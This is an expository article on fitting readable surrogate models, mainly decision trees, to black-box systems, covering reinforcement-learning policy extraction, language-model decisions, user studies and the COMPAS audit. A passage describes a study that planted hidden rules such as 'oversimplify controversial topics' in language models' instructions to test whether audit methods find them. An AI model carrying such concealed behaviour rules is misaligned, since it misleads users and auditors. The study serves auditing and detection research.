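| Cart-pole | 2 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Toy Pong | 16 | 250 | 250 | It never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 385 | 21 | 21 | How far a state can shift before the action changes, at five states |
| Half-cheetah | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

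The weighting made the trees much smaller. To reach the perfect score of 21 on Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree with 3,984 leaves, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, it needed 1,730 leaves and VIPER needed 64.

Checking the tree on one Atari Pong state took under three seconds. A leading network verification tool, run on a network trained on the same inputs, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

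Some of these proofs hold only under narrow conditions. The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole stays close to upright. The researchers also tried to prove that the cart-pole controller was *stable*, meaning that it settles at its goal, but found that neither the tree nor the network was. They had to extract a new tree from a different controller designed for stability, and even then could guarantee stability only very close to the goal.

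In toy Pong, the verification software found a fault in a tree that had played perfectly in tests. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two repairs, adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, and the software confirmed that either one made the game safe.

The original network didn't have this fault. It might have had others, but the researchers had no way to check. A proof about an extracted tree therefore guarantees nothing about the network unless the tree matches it in every state. The proof is useful to someone who runs the machine with the tree, but not to an auditor of a machine that still runs on the network.

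### A controller that treats left and right differently

An extracted tree can still reveal faults in a controller. Bastani and colleagues, who extracted the diabetes tree, also extracted an eight-leaf tree from a cart-pole policy that balanced the pole perfectly. Given the physics of the problem, the correct push shouldn't depend on the cart's position on the track, and it should reverse if left and right are swapped in the state. The tree showed that the policy had neither symmetry.

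They traced both faults to the simulation in which the policy had learned. The cart always started from about the same place, so its position and velocity were closely related and the policy could use either. The pole usually fell to the left first, so the policy mostly learned to handle that case. The policy could score perfectly in the same simulation despite both faults, but it might fail if the cart started elsewhere or the pole fell to the right.

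The tree might have used the cart's position only as a stand-in for its velocity. The researchers checked for this kind of error by comparing the tree's predictions about symmetry with the policy's own behaviour, and the two matched. An analyst who already suspected the problem could have skipped the tree and tested the policy directly on pairs of mirror-image states. The tree was useful because it showed which symmetry to test.

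Such small trees don't always match the policy closely. On mountain car, another standard control problem with only two inputs, the researchers' tree had a fidelity of 81.3%, against 78.6% for CART. A tree that takes a different action from the policy in almost one state in five could follow a very different route.

### Policy extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent results show that harder control tasks need trees too large to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves. Most of its trees scored about as well as their networks, but the trees for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated robots, scored much lower, probably because they needed more leaves. On LunarLander, the tree scored much higher than its network. The paper suggests that the network had adapted too closely to its training and that the simpler tree generalised better.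 The gap in scores means that the tree doesn't describe what the network does.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues for a competing method, says that VIPER doesn't scale to control problems with many inputs or continuous actions. VIPER can handle at least one such problem, half-cheetah, where its tree kept 96% of the network's reward, but that tree has 4,879 leaves, too many for a person to read.

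A large tree is less of a problem when it will be analyzed by a computer. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted one tree to each agent in a team, using 100,000 recorded states and actions and 50 inputs. The trees had about 1,800 leaves each with a limit of 15 questions per path, and about 4,200 with a limit of 20. To give people an overview, the paper counts how often each input appears. Distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of the questions, communication for 12% and distance to the boundary for 9%. The paper calls this an audit trail, but the percentages, like other importance scores, don't show how the inputs combine.

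*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies trees to a team of traffic light controllers, one at each of seven intersections in Ingolstadt. A tree for one intersection can describe when that light changes without showing how the seven controllers work together. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes an earlier extension of VIPER for producing a good tree for each agent but ignoring their coordination.

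Other researchers have stopped copying networks and instead search directly for a good small tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that a small tree can perform badly when it imitates a complex policy, because imitation wastes its few questions. Direct search can do much better than VIPER at the same size, and *SPOT* (2025) also recommends it. This approach suits someone who needs a readable controller. However, the tree can't show an auditor what an existing controller does, because it wasn't fitted to that controller's answers.

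### Questions about whole images

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. An ordinary decision tree would test individual pixels, such as whether pixel 403 is darker than 50%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from the tree even if it had perfect fidelity.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced these with questions about the whole image. Each question has a *filter*, which is a set of weights, one per pixel. The tree multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

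$$p(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(x \cdot w + b)\bigr)$$

Here x is the image, w is the filter, b shifts the threshold, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A larger β moves that probability closer to 0 or 1. As in other soft trees, an image goes partly down both branches. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

This softness lets the training program adjust all the filters at once in small steps, whereas a greedy program would choose one question at a time. To explain a decision, the analyst follows the most probable path. The tree has 255 filters, but each path uses only eight, so a reader needs to look at only eight for any one image. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include all 255 filters.

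A weighted sum of 784 inputs is normally unreadable, but an analyst can read these filters by displaying the weights as a picture. In one small tree, a question near the bottom separated 3s from 8s, and its filter highlighted the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the board game Connect 4, the first filter separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

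The table gives the accuracy of trees trained on the real outcomes, trees trained with a network's help, and the networks.

| Data | Tree without a network | Tree with a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 outcomes | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Printed letters, as numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, though their figures set limits on it. On the digits, the tree misclassifies 3.24% of images and the network 0.79%. If the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes, with the same wrong answers, the two would disagree on 2.45% of images. If they never misclassified the same image, they would disagree on 4.03%. So fidelity is between about 96% and 97.5%. The same calculation for the letters gives only 77% to 85%. The letter tree is also harder to read, since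 its inputs are measurements and its filters don't form pictures.

On the digits, Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the network's predictions and the true labels, and they meant people to use the tree in place of the network. The tree is therefore not a pure surrogate, because some of its behaviour comes from the labels. Someone who wants to know how the network decides would do better to train a tree on the network's predictions alone.

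### Questions about named concepts

Another way to avoid tests on pixels is to describe each image with quantities that people have names for, and fit an ordinary tree to those. In VIPER's Atari Pong example, the original network took only the screen as input, while the tree that copied it used the position and velocity of the ball and similar measurements for the paddle. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method that builds its tree on *sprites*, the movable objects in a video game, and their positions.

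Pong is an easy case because a few numbers describe everything important on the screen. Photographs require a separate step to measure the concepts, and an error in that step looks like a disagreement between the tree and the black box. The list of concepts can also be incomplete. For example, an analyst might list only the animal's ears, muzzle and fur when approximating the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If 80% of the photographs of animals with the same ears, muzzle and fur contain snow, the classifier labels 80% of them "wolf". A tree has to give all these photographs the same label, so its fidelity on them can't exceed 80%, whatever its size.

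In general, if c(x) is the list of concept values for image x, the highest possible fidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Bigl[\max_y \Pr\bigl[f(x)=y \mid c(x)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Because adding leaves can't raise this limit, an analyst whose large tree still has low fidelity should improve the list of concepts. Comparing photographs that have the same concept values but get different answers may reveal a missing concept. High fidelity is less informative, because a tree that uses ears and muzzles can match a classifier that uses snow if these features occur together in the test photographs.

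### Training a network that is easier to copy

A developer has an option that an outsider doesn't, which is to change the black box so that a small tree fits it better. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, call this *tree regularization*. They train the network to minimise

$$\sum_n \text{loss}\bigl(y_n, \hat y(x_n, W)\bigr) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

W stands for the network's weights, and the loss measures its prediction errors. To find Ω(W), the researchers fit a tree to the network's current predictions and count the tests it applies to an average case. The penalty λ therefore pushes the network towards predictions that a tree can reproduce with few tests.

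Training adjusts a network's weights by calculating how a tiny change in each one would affect the total. This doesn't work for Ω, because fitting a tree involves abrupt choices. A second, small network is therefore trained to estimate the number of questions from the first network's weights, and this estimate is used to train the first network.

They tested the method on speech recordings and on the records of patients with sepsis and HIV. Among networks that trees could imitate in few decision steps, those trained with the new penalty predicted better than those trained with standard penalties on large weights. They also outperformed decision trees of similar size trained without a network. Even with the new penalty, the trees disagreed with their networks on 7% to 19% of test cases across 12 prediction tasks, including one on artificial data.

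One of the sepsis trees predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure, and low mortality for some with organ failure. A specialist who saw this began to look for factors missing from the data. But in the researchers' test on a similar network, fidelity was lowest for deaths in hospital, at 81%, so the tree's strange predictions may not match the network's. Querying the network about patients who reach a strange branch would be a sensible step before trying to explain the branch.

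The method can also reduce accuracy. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a strong penalty forces the whole network to be simple, even if some kinds of case need a complicated rule. They divide the cases into regions that experts recognise, such as levels of illness in intensive care, and fit a tree to each. They mainly penalise the regions whose trees have the longest paths, because penalising the total path length tended to make easy regions trivial and leave hard ones complicated.

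In a toy problem with five regions and some wrong labels in the training data, they compared three networks:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for everything | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Here even the single-tree penalty slightly improved accuracy, because it stopped the network from learning the wrong labels. With a stronger penalty, the network learned only a single straight boundary. On the real data sets, the regional trees had an average fidelity of 89%. A higher penalty would raise fidelity close to 100%, but the network would be little more than a set of trees and would lose the accuracy that justified using a network.

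The two papers differ on how practical this is. In 2017 the researchers reported that training took less than twice as long as usual, and that with a strong penalty, repeated runs gave nearly identical trees. By 2019 they had found the original method unreliable, because the estimate of the number of questions was very sensitive to its settings and repeated runs often converged to different solutions. Their fixes included training the estimator on more data and pruning the trees. Updating the estimator took about 27 seconds for a single tree and 46 seconds for five regions, compared with 2.4 seconds for an ordinary round of training. A developer can update it less often to save time.

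### Surrogates for a language model's decisions

Few published studies fit a readable global surrogate to a language model's decisions, and most of those fit formulas or lists of rules rather than a single decision tree. Published tests on lending, grading or content moderation are especially scarce, so most of the evidence comes from medical estimates and artificial tasks.

In the largest of these experiments, Han, Kim and colleagues (*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, 2026) invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each, described each patient in sentences, and asked three language models for the patient's chance of heart disease within ten years. They collected ten answers per patient from each model and fitted a weighted sum of the risk factors to each model's 200,000 answers.

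They then asked the models to estimate how well patients' kidneys filter blood, from age, sex, race and a blood test. Medical bodies once used a formula that raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, and have since rejected that adjustment. The surrogates showed that GPT-4 raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.8%. All three are old models now, and a surrogate for one version is weak evidence about later versions.

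The race result is convincing because the researchers set race independently of the other inputs, so it couldn't act as a proxy for any of them. But they chose the surrogate's form in advance, copying the medical formula, in which race multiplies every estimate by the same factor. If a model adjusted for race only in older patients, this surrogate would spread the effect over all patients, while a decision tree could have shown that it was limited to the older ones.

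It is also unclear how closely the surrogates match the models on individual patients. Han and colleagues' heart surrogates ranked risk slightly better than two standard calculators on the records of 357,113 people in Britain, but this test measured the surrogates' accuracy rather than their fidelity to the models. For kidney function, GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7 and its surrogate's was 111.0, but estimates with similar averages can still differ widely for individuals. The models' answers also bunched around particular values, which the smooth formula didn't reproduce.

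For longer texts, the analyst first has to decide what counts as an input. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, asked GPT and Llama models to explain topics such as poverty and climate action. He had each model score the topics on 11 properties, including how controversial, technical or familiar they are. He described each answer by its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity.

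Sovrano planted 14 hidden rules in the language models' instructions, such as "if a topic is controversial, oversimplify it", so that he would know what a correct surrogate looked like. RuleFit, which produces weighted rules, often missed rules that combined several conditions. On a measure of how often the top-ranked rule was the planted one, RuleFit averaged 0.314 and Sovrano's method, which uses Shapley values to guide the search for rules, averaged 0.571. Even Sovrano's method often ranked another rule first, although the planted rules were simpler than many real ones.

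Scores also make it harder to invent probes. An analyst can't easily think of a topic with a controversy score of 0.8 and a technicality score of 0.2, so Sovrano had to use the existing topics with the closest scores. TREPAN's method of generating new probes for a particular branch would be hard to apply for the same reason.

The choice of surrogate can affect which factor appears to drive a decision. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) studied choices between options with four attributes. It compared the attribute that a language model named as decisive with the one that mattered most in a surrogate. The main results hardly changed between similar surrogates, but a simple sum of effects and a table covering every combination of differences agreed less often on which attribute was decisive. An auditor's claim that a model misstates its reasons should therefore hold with more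 than one kind of surrogate.

### Answers that change with repetition and wording

A language model that samples its words at random can approve an applicant on one run and refuse the same applicant on the next, which limits how closely a tree can match it, since a tree always gives the same answer. Suppose a lender's language model always gives the same answer for 80% of applicants and approves each of the others 70% of the time. The best possible tree gives the model's more common answer for every applicant, so its fidelity is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%. Two runs of the model itself agree on only 91.6% of applicants. A tree with 93% fidelity would be one percentage point below the maximum, but an analyst who didn't repeat any queries might attribute all of the 7% disagreement to errors in the tree.

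In the heart-disease test, Han and colleagues collected ten answers per patient, so a surrogate can describe the average answer. In the kidney test they collected only one per patient. Sovrano turned off random sampling when the model scored topics, and used enough topics to check statistically that the scores were related to the answers. Averaging and turning off randomness both make a surrogate easier to fit, but they hide the model's inconsistency. An auditor should report that inconsistency separately, because it matters a great deal to an applicant who gets an unfavorable answer by chance.

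If an analyst writes every case from the same template, the surrogate describes the language model's response to that template and may not match its response when a triage nurse or loan officer phrases a case differently. The analyst can test this by submitting each case in several wordings and including the wording as an input to the tree. If the tree splits on that input, the wording affects the decisions. A small tree may leave out a weak effect, so it also helps to count how often the answer changes when only the wording does.

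*LAMP* (2025) fits local surrogates, in the form of weighted sums, to the probabilities that language models report for single cases. The fit, measured by R², was worse where a model was nearly certain. The paper attributes this mostly to the model barely responding to changes in the input there, which leaves little variation for a surrogate to reproduce. The same surrogate could still have a fidelity near 100%, because the model's decision hardly ever changes.

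### Why a narrow task works and open-ended behaviour doesn't

To fit and test a surrogate, an analyst needs a fixed list of inputs, a way to tell whether two outputs are the same, and a probing distribution. A language model that takes 20 fields from a loan application and outputs "approve" or "decline" meets these conditions, and from the outside it is much like any other black box.

A general-purpose assistant doesn't meet these conditions. Its input can be any text, including a long earlier conversation, and no short list of features covers everything that might affect the reply. Two runs of the same model can produce equally good letters with hardly a sentence in common, so even a perfect copy would rarely give identical answers. Sovrano's measurements avoid this problem by reducing each answer to a few numbers, but a surrogate can then predict only those numbers. It might show that the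 model writes shorter explanations of controversial topics, but not what the explanations leave out.

There is no natural probing distribution either. The analyst could sample last month's requests, but an auditor may worry most about a kind of request that rarely appears among them. If the model also acts over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages, a surrogate's errors can build up as they do in cart-pole.

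Even a surrogate for one narrow task, such as a tree fitted to a language model's loan decisions, no longer describes the system in use if the lender rewrites the model's instructions or lets applicants attach a letter. The tree also gives no information about what the model would write to an applicant who asks why it refused them.

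## Whether people can use the extracted trees

A fidelity score measures how well a tree matches a black box, but not whether people can read the tree. Studies with human participants test three abilities that are easy to confuse. *Following* a tree means working out the tree's answer for a case. *Predicting* the black box means working out the black box's answer. *Finding a fault* means noticing that the black box does something it shouldn't, such as refusing applicants because of their sex.

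A person can follow a tree perfectly and still predict the black box badly, because the tree itself can be wrong. If a reader follows a yes-or-no tree correctly with probability q, the tree's fidelity is p, and the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the black box correctly with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The second term covers cases where the tree is wrong but the reader misreads it and happens to get the right answer. If q is 91% and fidelity is 95%, the reader is right about the black box 87% of the time. If fidelity is 75%, this falls to about 70%.

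### Reading a tree and a rule list

Bastani and colleagues tested the tree they extracted from the diabetes forest with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. Each student answered five questions about the tree, which had 31 nodes (15 splits and 16 leaves), and five matching questions about a shorter rule list, in random order. The researchers asked them to skip any question they couldn't answer in a minute or two. One question was whether patients over 50 who were otherwise healthy and took no medication were at high risk "according to the decision tree". Another was which group of patients a hospital should target with a programme to help smokers quit.

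Across the five questions, the students were significantly more accurate with the tree, although it was much larger. They had the most trouble with the rule list on a question that required them to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. A reader of a rule list has to remember which cases the earlier rules decided, whereas the path in a tree shows this.

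All of these questions test whether people can follow a surrogate. The researchers checked separately whether the correct answers for each surrogate also held for the forest, using four of the five questions. All four answers from the tree matched the forest, and three of the four from the rule list did.

That is a weak test of prediction. A difference of one question in four could easily be chance, and the questions were about groups rather than individual patients. The researchers used the forest's most common answer within a group as its answer for that group. If the tree classified everyone in a group as high-risk and the forest classified 60% of them as high-risk, they would count as matching, but a student who used the tree to predict the forest would be wrong about 40% of the patients.

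The same students also read a tree and a decision set extracted from the cart-pole controller. Two of the three questions asked whether the surrogate had a symmetry that a good controller should have, such as whether its action ignored the cart's position. Most students answered each question correctly, with no significant difference between the formats, and the correct answers were all true of the controller too. This task is closer to finding a fault, but the students only had to confirm a fault that the researchers had already described.

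### Trees, tables and rules

Trees were not the easiest format in other studies. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, trees that split in two at each question, ordinary if-then rules, and rules whose conditions combine several inputs. Tables did significantly better on participants' accuracy, speed and confidence in their answers, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

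According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They had to classify cases, check statements against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The last task may suit tables particularly well, since people can compare two tables with the same layout row by row, while two trees can express the same rule with their questions in a different order.

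Piltaver and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 50 students compared pairs of models and judged trees easier to understand than rules. But the study measured only their opinions, not how well they could use either format.

Any decision tree can be rewritten as a table with one row per leaf without changing its fidelity, so an analyst can present the same surrogate both ways. The table is convenient for looking up a case, and the tree makes it easier to see which cases share conditions.

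### What makes a tree hard to read

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people, including data-mining experts and novices, 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 leaves. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each split, and the *question depth* (how far down the tree someone has to go to find the answer), and found that question depth mattered most.

This suggests that the number of leaves, the usual measure of a tree's size, is a poor guide to how hard the tree is to use. A balanced tree with 16 leaves decides every case after four questions. If the 16-leaf tree is one long chain, with a leaf hanging off each question, some cases need 15 questions, and the average is 8.4 if each leaf receives the same number of cases. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measuring a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves. Wu and colleagues' training penalty is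 similar, since it is based on the average number of questions needed to decide a case.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied how the size of a decision set affects people's ability to use it. They wrote the rules by hand rather than extracting them from a black box. The rules described imaginary aliens' food preferences and medicines, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Online participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or say whether a recommendation would be correct after an input changed.

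Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, added about six seconds. Surprisingly, people were slower when a concept was named and defined once than when it was written out in full each time. The researchers suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

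None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and think that any difficulty therefore made them slower rather than less accurate. The longest decision sets had only ten lines, so the results don't show that people could use trees with the several hundred or several thousand leaves that some control policies need.

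People made significantly more mistakes when asked about a changed input than when asked to work out a recommendation, and they usually took longer. A refused applicant who wants to know what would get them approved has to answer this harder kind of question. This is another reason to query the black box about the change instead of leaving the applicant to work it out from a tree.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. The researchers say many were rushing to collect their payment, which is plausible, but some may have found the rules too hard. The high accuracy among those who remained is therefore not a good estimate of how well the general public would do.

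### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people catch its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only the model's price, while others also saw its formula, a weighted sum of two or eight inputs. The model's prices were practically the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

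In the first experiment, participants had to guess the model's price for an apartment before seeing it. People who saw the two-input formula guessed best, followed by those who saw no formula, and those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worst. A surrogate accurate enough to be worth reading will often be more complicated than the eight-input formula.

The researchers then showed each participant the model's price and asked for their own estimate. For ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted the model's price. But those who saw the two-input formula stayed no closer to their model's price than those who saw an eight-input model without its formula.

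The most important result came from a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. Participants who could see the formula could have spotted the reason, but they corrected the price less than participants who couldn't see it. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average.

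The researchers think this happened because people who were busy with the formula overlooked how odd the apartment was. Their later experiments support this explanation. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

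These participants saw the model's actual formula, not an approximation, so low fidelity can't explain why they missed the mistake. A surrogate tree would add errors of its own. But the participants were pricing apartments one at a time, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. An auditor with an hour to study it might well object that it adds $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. The results are therefore a stronger argument against relying on a loan officer to catch errors by consulting a tree while deciding cases than against giving the tree to an auditor.

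There is similar evidence about explanations of single decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

Newer studies have been designed to test prediction and fault-finding more directly. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a planned study in which participants predict an AI agent's next move on a grid, first without an explanation and then with one. The first prediction provides a baseline for measuring what the explanation adds. Bastani and colleagues' study had no such baseline.

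*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tests whether people can tell when to ignore a digital assistant. Some participants see a decision tree with the path behind the assistant's suggestion highlighted. They should reject the suggestion if the path includes an irrelevant factor, such as rush-hour traffic. In an early version, a few participants said it was easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn to recognise a bad one, so a high score could have reflected a good memory instead of an ability to find faults. The researchers then changed the explanations, partly by enlarging the tree, and nobody in a pilot with 12 more people managed to memorise them.

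### Tools for reading surrogates

Several research groups have built interactive tools for exploring surrogates. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents one that draws the tree beside a table with one row per leaf. It shows the fidelity of the whole tree and of each node. The user can collapse branches and see how the overall fidelity changes, or set a target fidelity and have the program prune the tree to meet it.

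Five people with extensive machine-learning experience tried the tool. After some training, all of them could read the rules and their fidelity correctly, and two spent almost an hour exploring a model of credit risk. The test had no comparison group, so it shows that experts can operate the tool, but not that it helps them more than a printed tree would.

A faithful tree can also be large. On the credit data, Di Castro and Bertini's tree needed 101 nodes to match a neural network on 94% of cases and 319 to match it on 99.9%. The tree that students read in Bastani and colleagues' study had 31 nodes.

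*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) presents SuRE, a tool that arranges surrogate rules in a tree with one column for each input. A user interested in income can look down the income column to find every rule that tests it. Each node also shows how many cases it covers, what the black box predicts for them and how often the black box is wrong.

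Twenty-four students with machine-learning experience answered ten questions about the display, and 233 of their 240 answers were correct. Most questions involved reading or finding something on the screen, such as the node that covered the fewest loan applications, so this is again evidence about how well people can follow a tree.

Yuan and colleagues also watched seven data scientists, researchers and engineers at a bank use SuRE to describe how a loan model behaved. This was closer to real work, because the participants chose their own questions. They almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, although SuRE showed longer rules. They often wanted to change a threshold in a rule and see what happened, which SuRE didn't allow. Those who knew the subject well mostly used SuRE to check hunches, while the others looked at whatever stood out.

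If people generally stop at two conditions, they will miss some of what makes a tree more informative than a list of important factors. Two conditions are enough to describe the benefit paid to couples in which exactly one partner works, but the pattern in the diabetes forest involved three conditions: age, cholesterol and an unrelated diagnosis. Seven people at one bank are too few to establish a general limit, and a physician understood the diabetes pattern once the researchers had pointed to that part of the tree.

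In response to this finding, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) built *DeforestVis*, a tool that uses trees with only one question each. Each tree casts a weighted vote, and the surrogate's answer is the total. This suits the lender that compares income with debt, because high income can add to the total and high debt can subtract from it. But it can't represent the couples' benefit, because no choice of weights gets more than three of the four kinds of couple right. Readers would find each question easy to understand, but they couldn't learn the benefit's rule from them.

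Both SuRE and the tool by Di Castro and Bertini give users information about fidelity, and SuRE also lets them set a minimum fidelity for each rule. One of the bank's staff lowered the minimum to get a few simple rules as an overview. Fidelity didn't come up in the studies by Lage and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose participants read the actual rules or formula. None of these experiments compared people who knew a surrogate's fidelity with people who didn't. To measure the effect of knowing it, researchers could give two groups the same tree, tell only one group how often it is wrong and in which leaves, and ask both to predict the black box's decisions, including on cases where the tree is wrong.

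## Audits of systems in use and the case for replacing them

Companies seldom let outside auditors probe a system in use with made-up cases, so auditors often have to work from a file of past cases and the system's answers. The file may lack some of the inputs that the system used. An auditor can still fit a surrogate to such a file, but can't check a surprising result on the system itself. In the best-known example, COMPAS, three groups fitted readable models to much the same file and came to different conclusions about race.

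### What ProPublica fitted to COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of scores sold by the US company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The software gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending and another for the risk of violent reoffending. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

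In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of these scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains what it did next. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", so ProPublica counted anything above 4 as a higher score. It then fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. If p is the chance of a higher score, the fitted model is

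$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,\text{black} + 1.308\,\text{under 25} - 1.356\,\text{over 45} + 0.269\,\text{priors} + \dots$$

The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Reoffending is an odd term to include in a surrogate, because it happens after COMPAS produces the score. ProPublica included it to test whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend.

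The race term is positive, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same values on the other variables. The figure was 77% for violent reoffending. ProPublica's main article said the test had "isolated the effect of race".

ProPublica's 45% figure applies to one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who didn't reoffend, the formula gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a Black man of the same age and record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% more. If both men have ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, and the second is only 10% more than the first. The race term is the same in both comparisons, so the headline figure depends on the baseline ProPublica chose.

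ProPublica's second argument does not depend on a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk.

### The vendor's reply

Northpointe reanalysed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its main defence was *predictive parity*, which means that defendants with higher scores reoffend at the same rate in each group. In ProPublica's own figures these rates are close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show that the score is biased.

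Both sets of percentages are correct. Let r be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its higher scores that prove right, and m the share of its reoffenders that the system labels low-risk. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher score is then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

In ProPublica's data, r was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If Black defendants had been rearrested at the white rate, with v and m unchanged, 27% of those who were not rearrested would have had a higher score, instead of 45%. A system that is right equally often about both groups will therefore tend to produce more false alarms in the group with more rearrests. Which kind of equality matters more is a moral question that can't be settled with a surrogate. But the regression's finding that COMPAS scores Black defendants higher even when their age and record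 are the same does depend on the surrogate.

### How a surrogate can turn age into race

ProPublica's formula puts everyone into one of three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and ignores differences in age within each group. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that this treatment of age is badly wrong for COMPAS and undermines ProPublica's conclusion about race.

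The analysis used the raw scores that COMPAS calculates before converting them to a scale of 1 to 10. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the raw score as a weighted sum. Being older, and being older at first arrest, lower it, and all other factors, such as a history of violence, can only raise it. At any age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to someone whose current arrest is their first and to whom none of the other factors apply. If the data include such people at most ages, the bottom edge of a plot of score against age shows the effect of age alone.

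That edge is a curve, although the guide's formula implies a straight line. The researchers approximated it with straight pieces, using about 100 people for each score. For the violence score, the edge falls by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, by 0.070 until 35, by 0.040 until 48, and by 0.026 after that. By this estimate, an 18-year-old scores 0.92 points higher than a 24-year-old with the same record, whereas ProPublica's formula treats the two as equal.

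The error can look like an effect of race because the Black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. Suppose a system ignores race and marks everyone under 22 as high-risk. Among people under 25, 60% of racial group A are under 22, compared with 30% of group B. A surrogate that uses only race and whether someone is under 25 will show that people under 25 in group A are twice as likely to be marked high-risk as those in group B. That difference is real, but the system didn't use race to produce it. A surrogate that could split at age 22 would match the system perfectly without using race.

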